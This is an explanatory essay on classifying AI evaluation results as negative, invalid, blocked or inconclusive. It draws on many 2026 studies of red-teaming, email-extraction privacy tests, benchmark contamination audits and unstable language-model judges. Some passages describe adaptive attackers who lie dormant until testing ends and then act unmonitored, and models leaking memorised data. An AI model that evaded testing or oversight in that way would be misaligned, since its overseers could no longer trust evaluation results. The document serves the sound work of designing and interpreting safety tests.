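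None of the five outcomes describes this well. She cannot call it a success, because the true rate may be above the limit. If her criterion was that the whole interval must lie below 0.5%, the result is formally negative, but the company's customers would take that to mean the model leaks too much, which she has not shown either. "Narrowed" is wrong because the evidence covers the whole claim, and nothing blocked or spoiled the test. She needs more data. If she kept finding three leaks per thousand emails, about 5,000 emails would bring the whole interval under the limit.

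Some studies have a separate label for inconclusive results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) checks whether decision systems keep to a promised error limit of 5%. It calls a promise kept if the whole interval for the error rate is at or below 5%, broken if the whole interval is above 5%, and undetermined otherwise. The researchers repeated each undetermined case with 10,000 random draws instead of 2,000.

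In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, the best model answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%. The verdict was "undecided" because the interval, 87.1% to 96.0%, included the 95% threshold. The researchers had raised the threshold from 90% after seeing some results, but the interval also includes 90%, so the verdict would have been the same. The paper withdraws a finding from an earlier version of the benchmark that frontier models measurably failed. The researchers applied the rule by hand because their software does not produce a verdict while 38 planned measurements are missing.

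A third label such as "inconclusive" needs as exact a rule as "holds" and "fails". *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four studies of the software around a language model, sorted 15 claims under these three labels. One claim required an effect below −0.05, and its interval ran from −0.048 to 0.063. The plan said that such a claim fails if its interval lies "wholly on the other side of its boundary", but the two specific cases it then listed did not include this one. The researchers followed the general phrase, as their registered code did, and classed the claim as a failure, which gave four failures and five inconclusive claims. Following the list would have given three failures and six inconclusive claims.

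### Different names for the same outcomes

These outcomes have no agreed standard, and most studies define their own. Some use one name for results that differ in important ways. *Beyond Update Counts* (2026), a paper on models that keep learning while in use, sorts results into PASS, FAIL, INCONCLUSIVE and UNDEFINED. It uses UNDEFINED when a record is either missing or invalid, so a reader who sees only that label cannot tell whether the test was blocked or produced an invalid record.

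*Operational Identity* (2026) describes audits of whether software follows its own rules for treating two things as the same. An audit's verdict is INDETERMINATE if the auditor cannot establish the preconditions, often because privacy rules or trade secrets limit access. *Operational Identity* does not count this as a pass, because otherwise a company could make its system look compliant by preventing anyone from examining it.

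Labels for a negative result differ in strength. *Before the Choice* (2026), which looks for signs of a language model's choice before the model makes it, tested its main hypothesis once, on 293 pairs of cases. Three comparisons failed, so the verdict was NOT MET, and the paper rules out changing it to a success through later analysis. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of coding agents and a file of rules for them, uses the stronger label "refuted" and has a stricter requirement for it. The whole interval must lie in a range that the plan had defined as practically no effect. The paper gives no verdict with fewer than 20 observations.

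| Outcome | Closest labels in use |
|---|---|
| Success | SUPPORTED in Panossian's trial, PASS in *Operational Identity*, "kept" in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* |
| Negative | NOT_SUPPORTED in Panossian's trial, NOT MET in *Before the Choice*, "refuted" (stronger) in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* |
| Narrowed | Rarely a formal label; "narrow" in *MemStrata*, "narrowing" in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* |
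| Blocked | INDETERMINATE in *Operational Identity*, UNDECIDABLE in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* |
| Invalid | INVALID in Panossian's trial, UNDEFINED (also for missing records) in *Beyond Update Counts* |
| Valid but imprecise | "Inconclusive" in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, "undetermined" in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, "undecided" in *AusClinBench* |

"Blocked" is ambiguous, because in computer security it usually means a defence stopped an attack. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, uses it that way for software that controls what AI agents may do. Liu credits a defence with preventing an attack only if the harm did not occur and there is a sign that the defence acted, such as a refusal. The second condition keeps a defence from getting credit for an attack that failed on its own.

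### The SPECFORM trial

Panossian's SPECFORM trial is useful here even though it is not a safety study. Its plan set out in unusual detail how to sort the results, and one of its two stages then proved hard to sort.

Panossian wrote five short accounts based on psychological theories and presented each in two formats that shared the same key phrases. One format used ordinary sentences, and the other used three labelled lines: HOLD FIXED, INTERVENE and REQUIRED DIRECTION. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, turned each account into a program of 11 equations. The trial tested the claim that the labelled format would make the two models' programs behave more alike. It ran each combination of account, format and model 16 times, for a total of 320 requests, and tested all 320 programs in each of two stages. The first stage changed one input at a time and recorded how the outputs moved. The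 second changed two inputs together to see whether the effect of one depended on the other.

There were two main measures. One compares d, the distance between the two models' responses for the same account, under each format:

M = 2 × (d for prose − d for labels) / (d for prose + d for labels)

A positive M means the labelled format brought the programs closer together. The plan required M to average at least 0.15, a reduction in distance of about 14%. The other measure is the share of comparisons in which a program was closer to its partner for the same account than to programs for other accounts. This share had to reach 80% under the labelled format, compared with about 50% by chance.

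These thresholds were among 27 criteria. In both stages, each criterion was applied to the raw responses and to a rank-based version, and the claim had to pass all 108 of the resulting checks. Each stage also had 13 separate validity gates, one of which required the software to commit its scores before the formats were identified.

The plan also fixed what Panossian could write. If a validity gate failed, the verdict would be INVALID, and Panossian would name the fault and draw no conclusion. If the run was valid but any criterion failed, the verdict would be NOT_SUPPORTED, and Panossian would write that the hypothesis "was not supported under the frozen SPECFORM conditions" and list every failed criterion. For a SUPPORTED verdict, the plan contained a plain-language conclusion and a technical one, and Panossian could claim nothing beyond them.

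The claim passed 19 of the 108 checks. Programs matched their partners between 47% and 52% of the time, which is chance level. The only large effect was in the second stage, where M was 0.517 on the raw responses (p = 0.0013) but 0.069 on the ranks, less than half the required size. The plan required M to pass on both, so this measure failed too.

Panossian reports both stages as NOT_SUPPORTED. However, the trial had no positive control, and Panossian acknowledges that the smallest effect it could have detected is unknown. This is a concern because between 68% and 96% of the recorded changes in each output were exactly zero, meaning the programs mostly did not react to the inputs. The validity gates could show that the software had followed the plan, but not that the test was sensitive enough to find the effect.

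The project had also made three earlier attempts, all blocked. One stopped because a file was missing, and another because the computer went to sleep. The third completed all 320 paid requests before a check found that the next command could not run. Panossian computed no results in any of them.

### A failed gate and a negative verdict

The second stage passed 12 of its 13 validity gates. The trial ran each program twice, once through the test inputs in order and once in reverse, for 640 runs per stage. Three runs stopped because a routine check of the study's timestamp files took longer than 30 seconds, and Panossian repeated them. The stage therefore failed the gate that required every sample to finish on a single attempt, and the software recorded it as INVALID. The paper instead calls the stage valid, with the verdict NOT_SUPPORTED.

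There are good reasons to accept this reading. The check ran before the software had opened any sample, and no language model was involved. The calculation is deterministic, so repeating it gives the same numbers, and further repeats of the three executions gave identical output. The data for the other 317 samples had not changed. Panossian repeated the executions before analysing the stage, so the results could not have influenced the decision to repeat them. The stage failed 42 of its 54 checks, and three samples could hardly have reversed that. The overall claim had also already failed in the first stage, whose verdict Panossian sealed almost eight hours before analysing the second.

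The case against it is that the plan required all 13 gates to hold and forbade retries. The paper's recovery guide says to stop if a stage ends with a failed record. The registered analysis software would not continue from that record, so Panossian ran the same analysis through a separate program. The project's data files describe this as a "disclosed post-hoc repair analysis, not a registered confirmatory test". The paper is also inconsistent about whether the failed gate was one of the faults the plan treated as fatal. One passage identifies the gate with an item on the list of those faults, and another says that every condition on the list held.

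Under the definitions used here, the stage is negative with a deviation, because the timeouts did not affect what the scores measured. But Panossian had registered a stricter rule, under which any failed gate makes a stage invalid. Relaxing that rule afterwards means deciding whether a fault matters once the results are known, which the rule was meant to prevent. It would be more accurate to report the stage as invalid under its plan and then present the finding of no support, labelled as a re-analysis. If the stage had passed all 54 checks, many readers would have objected to a success that depended on overlooking a failed gate, and the same standard should apply to a negative result.

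The problem was avoidable, and Panossian recommends that a future plan include a limited retry rule for technical failures, with a check that the repeated data match.

### Following the failure branches

Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, also wrote the permitted claims in advance, one for each branch of a decision tree, and the results fell under several of the failure branches. The study used a very small language model that solves invented problems about cause and effect. Earlier work had found that the model's internal activations contain the correct causal structure, although its answers follow misleading correlations. Xun wanted to locate that structure and make the model use it.

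Three early gates failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage. For example, the plan required at least 25 of 50 problems to be measurable, and only 11 were. Xun then located the structure by copying activations into the model from a counterpart that answered correctly. On average this restored 89% of the missing behaviour, above the 50% the plan required.

The copying works only if someone already has the correct counterpart, so Xun built a system that didn't need it. A detector identified which problems needed help, and the system then adjusted the model's activations. A measure of the model's pull towards the misleading answer had to fall to 0.08, but it stayed at 0.382. The prepared sentence for this branch was that release "is not achieved at this resolution with this method".

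The first explanation in Xun's log was that the adjustment disturbed the model without helping it. But the individual records showed that the detector had never triggered in 2,400 answers to problems that needed help, so the system had never adjusted anything. The result is a valid negative for the claim that the whole system works, because the detector is part of the system, but the test was invalid for the claim that the adjustment helps, because no adjustment was made. The prepared sentence remained true only because it was vague enough to cover both explanations.

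Xun registered an amendment that removed the detector and applied the adjustment every time, at half and at full strength. The amendment defined three main verdicts (a clear effect, no sufficient effect and something in between) and two fallbacks for results too weak or too odd to classify. The pull towards the wrong answer fell to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength, still far above 0.08. The verdict was therefore no sufficient effect. Under that verdict the amendment prohibited a planned follow-up experiment, and Xun did not run it.

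The prepared sentence for that branch was too strong. It said the whole family of linear adjustments at that location "is bounded as a whole", meaning that no adjustment of this kind could work there. But Xun tried only two strengths, and the pull was still falling at the higher one, so the results cannot establish a ceiling. Xun argues that more strength would make other things worse, since the model's answers also became less sensitive to the true causal effect. That is plausible, but Xun did not test it. Writing a sentence in advance keeps a researcher from embellishing a poor result, but it can commit her to a conclusion that the data do not support. A safer template leaves blanks for the figures and the conditions. For the email test it might read: "In [number] runs on [model version], the attack recovered at most [number] of [number] emails."

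## When a campaign is invalid rather than negative

A result of zero leaks can be a real finding or the product of a broken test. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes the same problem in recordings of people's bodily responses, where a failed measurement and an absent effect "produce the same number". A campaign is invalid rather than negative if the test would not have shown the effect had it been there, or if the score does not measure the quantity named in the plan.

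Controls mostly check whether a test can show an effect, and a score that measures the wrong thing is easier to overlook. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, a model that could choose between only two verdicts made a strong claim about its quest in 38 of 40 games. When a third verdict, "incomplete", was added in the same four game set-ups, the model chose it 28 times and made strong claims in only 7 of 40 games. Treating the original 38 as a measure of overconfidence would therefore be a mistake, because that score mostly reflected the limited choice of verdicts.

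### When a control fails

A positive control can fail because the test is weak or because the control itself is badly made, so the control needs its own check.

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) built an audit for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a test's questions during training. The audit compares a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on rewritten versions, since a model that memorised the originals should score higher on them. To test whether the audit would detect contamination, they deliberately trained models on some of the questions and then audited those models.

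Study 4 used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The training data included 100 leaked questions and excluded another 100. The audit could be interpreted only if accuracy improved by at least 5 percentage points more on the leaked questions than on the excluded ones. Instead, accuracy fell by 18 points on the leaked questions and rose by 4 on the others, a difference of −22 points.

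The cause was a mismatch between the training records and the scoring. Each record listed the options and ended with a letter, such as "Answer: A." The scoring software did not list the options, but checked which option's text the model rated most likely to follow the question. The model had learned in training to favour whichever option came first, and it picked that option for 68% of the leaked questions but only 19% of the questions it had never seen. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, fell from 1.01 to 0.16, so the training looked successful. Because the leak had not taken effect, there was nothing for the audit to detect, and Opoku and Banahene drew no conclusion about contamination from the study.

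Their plan also ruled out any further ARC studies, whatever happened. They ran one anyway, changing only the training record so that it contained the question followed by the text of the right answer. The difference rose to +0.490. The audit still detected nothing, because the rewritten questions kept the original answer options and the model did just as well on them as on the originals. This result is a valid negative for the claim that the audit detects such leaks.

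Breaking a stopping rule is normally suspicious, because a researcher can keep finding faults until she gets a result she likes. In this case anyone could see the fault by comparing the two scripts, and the new result exposed a serious weakness in the researchers' own tool. They still invite readers who object to the broken rule to treat Study 4 as the result and discount the later one.

For a negative control, Opoku and Banahene wrote 40 science questions, each with a supposed original and two rewrites. The questions had never been public, so no model could have memorised them. When the team scored the five models by the letter they gave, two did almost nine points better on the supposed originals than on the rewrites, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. A gap of nine points on the real benchmark would therefore have been poor evidence of contamination. Another negative control repeated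 the training without the leaked questions. It passed, because the largest difference was 2 points and the plan allowed up to 5. This showed that the 49-point effect came from the leak and not from the training routine.

Sometimes a failed control spoils only part of a result. In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, Chen (2026) trained models on two conflicting conventions for writing answers and studied how the order of the training data affects which one a model adopts. For one comparison, Chen had to score new models on a machine with a different setup, and first re-scored an old model there as a control. The old model's accuracy on the common convention hardly changed (42.5% against 42.4%), but its accuracy on the rare one rose from 5.75% to 9.0%. Reversing the training order had cut one convention's share of the correct answers from 87% to 3%, far more than this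 discrepancy could explain, so Chen kept the conclusion that the model had switched conventions. Chen left open whether the switch was equally strong in both directions, because that depended on small accuracies.

A treatment may also never reach the model, as in Xun's study, where the detector never triggered the adjustment. The rules in *EnvOS* distinguish this from a treatment that the model ignores. If a notice appears on the screen but the software fails to pass the image to the agent, the run does not count. If the agent could have opened the notice and didn't, the run counts, because not opening it is part of the agent's behavior.

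### The audit of language-model judges

Many evaluations use a second language model as a judge to score the answers. Haoyuan Zhu and Jie Zhang needed one to test whether a model can tell from part of a worked solution if the final answer will be right. Their plan required the judge to give repeatable scores first. It never did, so they published an audit of the judge, *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. If they had used the scores anyway, their original study would have been invalid instead of blocked.

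The two campaigns included 52,988 request attempts, but the main results are based on 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests. In the first campaign, GPT-4o-mini wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge, Qwen3.7-plus, received between a quarter and all of the steps and answered A or B, where one letter meant "correct". The software converted the probabilities of the two letters into a score.

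In the first version of this test, swapping the meanings of the letters tended to reverse the judge's ranking of the four solutions. The median correlation between the two rankings was −0.632, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. The judge's bias toward one letter affected its answers about as much as the solutions themselves did. Zhu and Zhang then asked each question with both letter assignments and averaged the answers.

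On a repeat, the typical averaged score moved by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, within the plan's limit of 0.03. But the plan also required a median correlation of at least 0.90 between the original and repeated rankings, and the median was 0.400. Of the 31 groups, 29 were below 0.90.

The solutions were almost tied, so the rankings could be unstable even though the scores were steady. In a typical group, the smallest gap between neighbouring scores was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a tiny change in a score could reorder the solutions. Twelve of the 32 groups, including one that the plan's rules later excluded, had exact ties. The problems were too easy. 78% of the solutions were correct, and only 16% of the problems had both correct and incorrect solutions. For the rest, there was no right way to rank the solutions.

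In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten solutions. At least 24 hours later, the researchers resent 100 of the requests, byte for byte. The plan required at least 99 of the rankings to be unchanged, but only 78 were. All 100 replies were in the correct format, and the provider's accompanying data showed no sign of a change.

The same replies score much better on other measures. The judge's first choice matched in 95 of the 100 cases, and the order of any two solutions matched 98.6% of the time. Zhu and Zhang could have used these figures to describe the judge as almost perfectly stable, but the plan prohibited picking a measure afterwards.

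They first called the problem "overnight drift", but a pre-registered follow-up showed that the delay was not the cause. They sent the 100 requests five times on each of two days. Typical agreement between rounds was 80.5% on the same day and 80.0% on different days. Changing providers did not solve the problem, since typical same-day agreement at four providers ranged from 74% to 88%.

The likely cause is that providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch slightly changes the calculations. On a server the researchers controlled, with software designed to prevent this, agreement was 98.7% when the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was busy. A busy server can therefore produce about as much instability as they had seen at the commercial providers, though this does not prove that it was the cause there.

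In a further test of what the judge's rankings measure, Zhu and Zhang planted arithmetic slips of known size and made 3,060 comparisons between a correct solution and a flawed one. The judge preferred the correct solution in 76% to 99% of cases across the different error sizes. This variation came mainly from the kind of slip, and within four of the five kinds, the judge did not catch bigger errors more easily. Its rankings may therefore help to separate correct solutions from flawed ones, but an evaluator should not use them to measure how serious an error is.

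More data would not have made the first campaign valid. The researchers simulated a design that asks the judge each question up to 500 times and averages the answers, which would take 748,000 calls. The design passed the 0.90 gate in 0 of 500 simulated attempts, and the median correlation was only 0.57. Averaging removes random variation, but it cannot rank tied solutions. The simulation treats the judge's earlier scores as the true probabilities, so its result applies to these problems and not to better-chosen ones.

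Zhu and Zhang conclude that researchers should measure their instrument before freezing a gate, using a pilot to find out how much scores vary across repeats and how far apart the cases are. They should then simulate the gate and keep it only if a healthy instrument would pass at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%. A pilot of about 1,000 calls, roughly 2% of the number Zhu and Zhang used, would have exposed both unreachable gates.

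### Faulty instrument or faulty plan?

Zhu and Zhang say that no judge of the kind they audited could have passed either gate. Their figures support this for the replay gate, because even the quiet private server fell short of 99%. But the two gates failed for different reasons.

The judge failed the 0.90 gate mostly because of the plan. Its scores were steady, but the researchers had asked it to rank solutions that were nearly all equally good, so a somewhat better judge would also have failed.

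The judge tested against the 99% gate was inconsistent. That made it unfit if the study's conclusions relied on the full order of ten solutions, but the gate was too strict if they relied only on the top choice. Zhu and Zhang recommend choosing a measure that matches the claim. They also estimate by simulation that combining nine rankings into one would raise agreement to 99.9%, so a plan that needed full rankings could have kept its threshold and paid for more calls.

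Where the fault lies determines what to repair, but it doesn't change the outcome. In both cases the researchers learned nothing about their original question. Lowering the gate after failing it would have defeated its purpose, so they need a new plan and new data.

An impossible success criterion is more misleading than an impossible gate, because the campaign runs to the end and returns a negative result regardless of the truth. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) tested whether stricter checks on an AI research system's proposals lead to better discoveries. The plan predicted that strong checks would beat medium ones and medium checks would beat weak ones. But the medium and weak checks chose the same proposal in 100 of 100 comparisons in one field and 99 of 100 in the other. A session's proposals were nearly always all acceptable or all unacceptable, so the medium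 check could rarely change the choice.

The failure of the full prediction therefore doesn't show whether medium checks help when there is something to catch. The strong check made different choices, and these were better in 10 of 14 cases in one field but only 1 of 23 in the other. That part of the prediction could have succeeded in both fields, so its failure in the second is a real negative. Researchers can avoid confusing invalid results with negative ones by writing a separate criterion for each comparison.

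### Complete data from a broken test

A broken evaluation can finish on schedule with no missing data. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, asked whether language models write better security tests for computer chips when the prompt spells out the security requirements. They planned to run each test on a correct chip design and on four versions with planted flaws. With 31 designs, three models, four prompts and five repeats, the plan required 1,860 model calls. All finished, and the provider accepted 1,857 of the responses, but only nine passed the check that the researchers' software applied before running a test.

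The software required tests to reset the chip in a specific way, but the instructions to the models omitted this rule. A three-call rehearsal did not reveal the omission because it ended before the software checked the reset, and even the sample answer from the rehearsal would have failed that check.

Under the plan, every failed reply counted as a failure to find the flaws. This would have produced almost all zeros for all four prompts, which a reader could have taken as evidence that security instructions make no difference. Xiao and colleagues traced the cause before comparing any prompts or models. They then reported the campaign as a failure of the instrument and gave no estimate of the prompts' effect. They also declined to analyse the nine valid replies separately, because those replies had happened to satisfy a rule the models were never told about and so were not a fair sample.

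The study had something like a positive control. A simple program without AI found 78 of the 124 planted flaws, which showed that the flaws were detectable. But the program used a template the researchers had written by hand, so its success could not show that a model would meet the software's requirements from the instructions alone.

Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, withdrew a result that may well have been correct. The study trained a small model to answer questions by following chains of relations, then tested whether a simple classifier could predict the answer from the model's internal state before the model had learned to give it. An early version of the experiment produced a complete result, including a p-value, while an explicit halt was in force. The check that should have caught this could not verify what Lam-Muir relied on it to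 verify.

Lam-Muir permanently stopped treating that result as confirmatory and repeated the experiment on independent data. The classifier was then right 5.6% of the time, against 2.5% by chance (p = 0.013), but Lam-Muir still does not count the earlier result as confirmatory. Under the definitions used here, running during a halt is a deviation, and it makes a result invalid only if the reason for the halt affected the scores. Under Lam-Muir's stricter rule, nobody has to decide whether the violation mattered after seeing an attractive result.

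Another part of the project returned "not evaluable" because the test data had too few suitable cases for the planned statistic. A positive control had shown that the procedure could return a positive verdict when given enough cases. This outcome is classed as blocked rather than invalid because it produced no score that anyone could misread.

Lam-Muir also rejected as invalid a plan to track the classifier's accuracy over the course of training. The plan used only questions that the model could not yet answer, so questions dropped out as the model learned them. A rise in accuracy could therefore have come from a change in either the model or the questions. Before collecting the data, Lam-Muir checked all 136 possible windows of two or more successive checks, and none had a fixed set of questions that lasted throughout and covered every type of answer. Without that search, the study would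 probably have produced a plausible but invalid curve.

Software can also break a rule it is supposed to enforce. *Nothing Breaks* (2026), a study of a tool that checks servers for quantum-resistant encryption, had a rule to stop if the tool's verdict was ever wrong. The code left one type of verdict out of its list of errors, reported that the rule had not been triggered, and continued. The researchers followed the written rule, discarded the run, and registered a corrected version as a new study.

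Zhu and Zhang had similar trouble with their follow-ups. In one, a setting never reached the provider and all 100 replies hit the length limit, so none was usable. In another, they required two hours between rounds, but the program meant to enforce the wait could not read the study's labels and let a round start after less than 11 minutes. They excluded the 618 attempts and changed the program to reject anything it cannot read.

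### Two ways to abuse the label

An evaluator can misuse the distinction between invalid and negative in either direction. In safety and privacy work, the easier mistake is to report that a test found nothing when it could not have found anything. A positive control prevents this only if it passes through every stage of the real test. In the invalid version of the email case, the control missed the 40-word cap because the cap applied only to the real model. The evaluator could have caught the cap by asking that model, during the main test, to repeat a 60-word passage she gave it. This would show whether a long reply can reach her script, though not whether she can extract memorised emails.

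She should also find out how often her decision rule detects an effect large enough to matter. In simulations of Opoku and Banahene's audit, the full rule for declaring contamination detected a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on the other. A null result from that rule is therefore very weak evidence against a ten-point advantage, even if every step worked.

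The opposite abuse is to call a valid result invalid because it is unwelcome. No test is perfect, so someone who looks for a fault will usually find one. The best protection is to list in the plan which faults invalidate a campaign, with numbers where possible, such as Thomas and colleagues' limit on unusable answers. The plan should also include a retry rule like the one Panossian recommends. Whoever decides whether a fault matters should do so before seeing how it affects the result, as Xiao and colleagues did.

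Researchers may still criticise an instrument after a negative result, but the criticism is a hypothesis to test in another study. After the main test in *Before the Choice* failed, the researchers examined possible reasons using separate exploratory data. They specified that any new claim would need new test data and positive controls for both sides of the comparison.

It also helps to keep replaced results on file. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tested whether small models can learn to repair their own code. One comparison, with a sampling budget of 12, showed a gain of 6 percentage points (p = 0.014). The comparison that replaced it used a matched budget of 8 and found no effect. *Form, Not Content?* kept both results and marked the first as superseded so that nobody could later present it as the finding.

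Some findings remain valid even when a control fails. Suppose the evaluator had recovered only 12 of the 100 invented emails but tested the real model anyway, recovered seven real emails and confirmed each one against the company's records. Under her plan, she could not report a rate, and the true number of leaks could be much higher. But the seven emails would be genuine however weak the attack was, so the company could not use the failed positive control to dismiss them. If the negative control had failed instead, because her script was counting a standard legal footer as a match, the seven would be in doubt until she had checked by hand that they were not footer matches.

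## How much a negative finding can show

A valid test that finds no problem may still have missed a small one. Suppose the evaluator recovers 91 of the 100 invented emails and none of the 1,000 real ones. This is a non-detection, because the attack worked but its result stayed below the threshold. But if the model recites one email in 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no such email about 61% of the time. A small test can also show "no significant difference" between two models when one is much safer than the other. Neither result is evidence of safety until the evaluator states in the plan how large an effect the test could have missed.

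### Zero failures in n trials

When a test records no failures, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. If each trial fails with probability p, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 100 clean trials the limit is 2.95%, and with 300 it is 0.99%. A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures over a million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a million uses, an evaluator would need about three million clean trials.

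The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not how likely the model is to be safe. A model that fails 1% of the time will get through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. The plan should also say whether the limit is one-sided, as here, or the top of a two-sided 95% interval, which is about 3.7/n.

For the email test, zero leaks in 1,000 emails gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the leak rate, or up to 3,000 emails in an archive of a million. Her 15 runs all use the same emails, so they don't increase the sample to 15,000. Some privacy gates apply to the upper limit because of the gap between it and the observed rate.

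Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, found the same gap when testing the language model Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. The model failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 problems. When they ran it again with no training in between, it solved seven of the 25 once each. Zero successes in 128 attempts puts the upper limit on the model's success rate on a problem at 2.3%, so the team avoids calling such problems unsolvable.

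### Dependent trials and unusual ones

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but test prompts often come from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 300 prompts from 12 templates and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 prompts are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.3%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final report.

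It also matters whether an evaluation counts prompts or responses. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive single responses, but as Kaur points out, nobody can work out from the published figures what share of the responses were harmful.

The trials must also resemble real use. A clean result bounds the failure rate only for the kind of input tested, and a model could still fail on every input of another kind. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, though, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how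 risk grows as a model answers more queries, but it also assumes the queries stay similar.

Attackers break both assumptions. They adjust each prompt after reading the last reply, so they search for inputs that a random sample would probably miss. Once they find a prompt that works, they can reuse it or publish it. They can also stay inactive until the test is over. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Inderjeet Singh (2026) shows that no test can limit the harm from an attacker who does this and then has unmonitored access.

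When a dangerous task has several steps, evaluators often test an AI agent on each step separately, because it rarely completes the whole task. This also makes a negative finding harder to interpret. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four steps and an agent that failed all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it could make at least 169 attempts in deployment before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps its progress, it could make only 10, because it needs any four successes rather than four in a row. Both figures assume that the agent is no better at each step in deployment than it was in the test, which the test cannot show.

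### Power and the smallest effect of interest

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Kaur simulated comparisons between a model that produces harmful output for 1% of prompts and an improved one that does so for 0.5%. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the power was 22.6%. An evaluator would therefore fail to find this twofold difference statistically significant about three times in four. Reaching 80% power would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

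The same 520 prompts are adequate for testing whether a model's harm rate is as high as 1%. A model with that rate would produce no harmful output across all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. A plan should therefore include a power calculation for the specific claim being tested.

To calculate power, an evaluator first has to choose the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest that would change somebody's decision. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, a guide for biologists by Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), says this choice depends on the setting and the consequences of acting on the result. For example, someone comparing two chatbots might tolerate a one-point rise in rude answers but not the same rise in answers that give instructions for making a nerve agent.

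When psychologists have no theoretical or practical reason to choose a particular smallest effect of interest, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests using the smallest effect that their budget allows them to detect reliably. This is a poor rule for safety testing, because a developer who spent less on the test would be allowed a larger increase in harm. If the budget is too small to detect the effect that matters, the developer should state this in the plan.

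Researchers should also set the threshold for an unimportant effect before they see the results. *JudgeSense* (2026), which studies how the wording of a prompt affects language-model judges, treats changes under 0.02 as unimportant but discloses that it set this threshold after seeing the first judge's results. For one task, nine of 24 estimates were under the threshold. But 13 of the 24 came from samples too small to detect an effect of the size they showed, so the paper does not conclude that wording has no effect there.

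### Testing for equivalence

Researchers often take a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based this only on a non-significant test. In an equivalence test, the researcher instead starts by assuming that a difference large enough to matter exists, and has to produce enough data to reject that assumption.

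The usual method for showing equivalence is two one-sided tests, or TOST. Suppose a developer updates a chat model and wants to show that the share of harmful requests it complies with has changed by less than two percentage points, the margin used in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The null hypothesis of one test is that the share rose by at least two points, and the null hypothesis of the other is that it fell by at least two. If the developer can reject both at the 5% level, it can call the versions equivalent within that margin. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −2 and +2 points, because that interval leaves out 5% at each end, one end for each test.

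In the first row below, the standard error of the difference is 1.02 points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the one-point estimate, from −0.7 to 2.7.

| Requests to each version | Old version complies | New version complies | 90% interval for the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 60 (6%) | −0.7 to 2.7 points | Undecided |
| 5,000 | 250 (5%) | 300 (6%) | 0.3 to 1.7 points | Shown to be small |
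| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) | 3.1 to 6.9 points | Shown to be large |

An ordinary significance test would be misleading in the first two cases. With 1,000 requests, the difference is not significant (p = 0.33), although the increase could be more than two points. With 5,000 requests, the difference is significant (p = 0.03), although the data show that the increase is below two points. Tomek and colleagues describe the second kind of effect as present but negligible. In the third case, the whole interval is above the margin, which meets the criterion for what *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) calls a minimum-effect test.

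A developer who only needs to rule out an increase can drop the test for a decrease. If the result is undecided, she can collect more data, but only if the plan includes a rule for doing so.

Xu and colleagues report an undecided result from testing whether training a model on its own answers made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A test with ten prompts showed a ten-point drop in refusals, which disappeared with 50 prompts. Three repeats gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and only the 11.5-point drop was statistically significant. The team concluded that any change was smaller than about 11 points and declined to say whether the training was safe or harmful. "No effect on safety" would have been a poor summary, because an 11-point drop would be serious.

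In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Amogh Singh (2026) audited public claims that a compressed model (one shrunk to run more cheaply) performs as well as the original. None of the 16 eligible claims stated a margin in advance. In a separate experiment, two compressed versions of a model answered the same 1,000 mathematics problems, and their average scores differed by only 0.58 points. But one version was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of the problems, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the averages.

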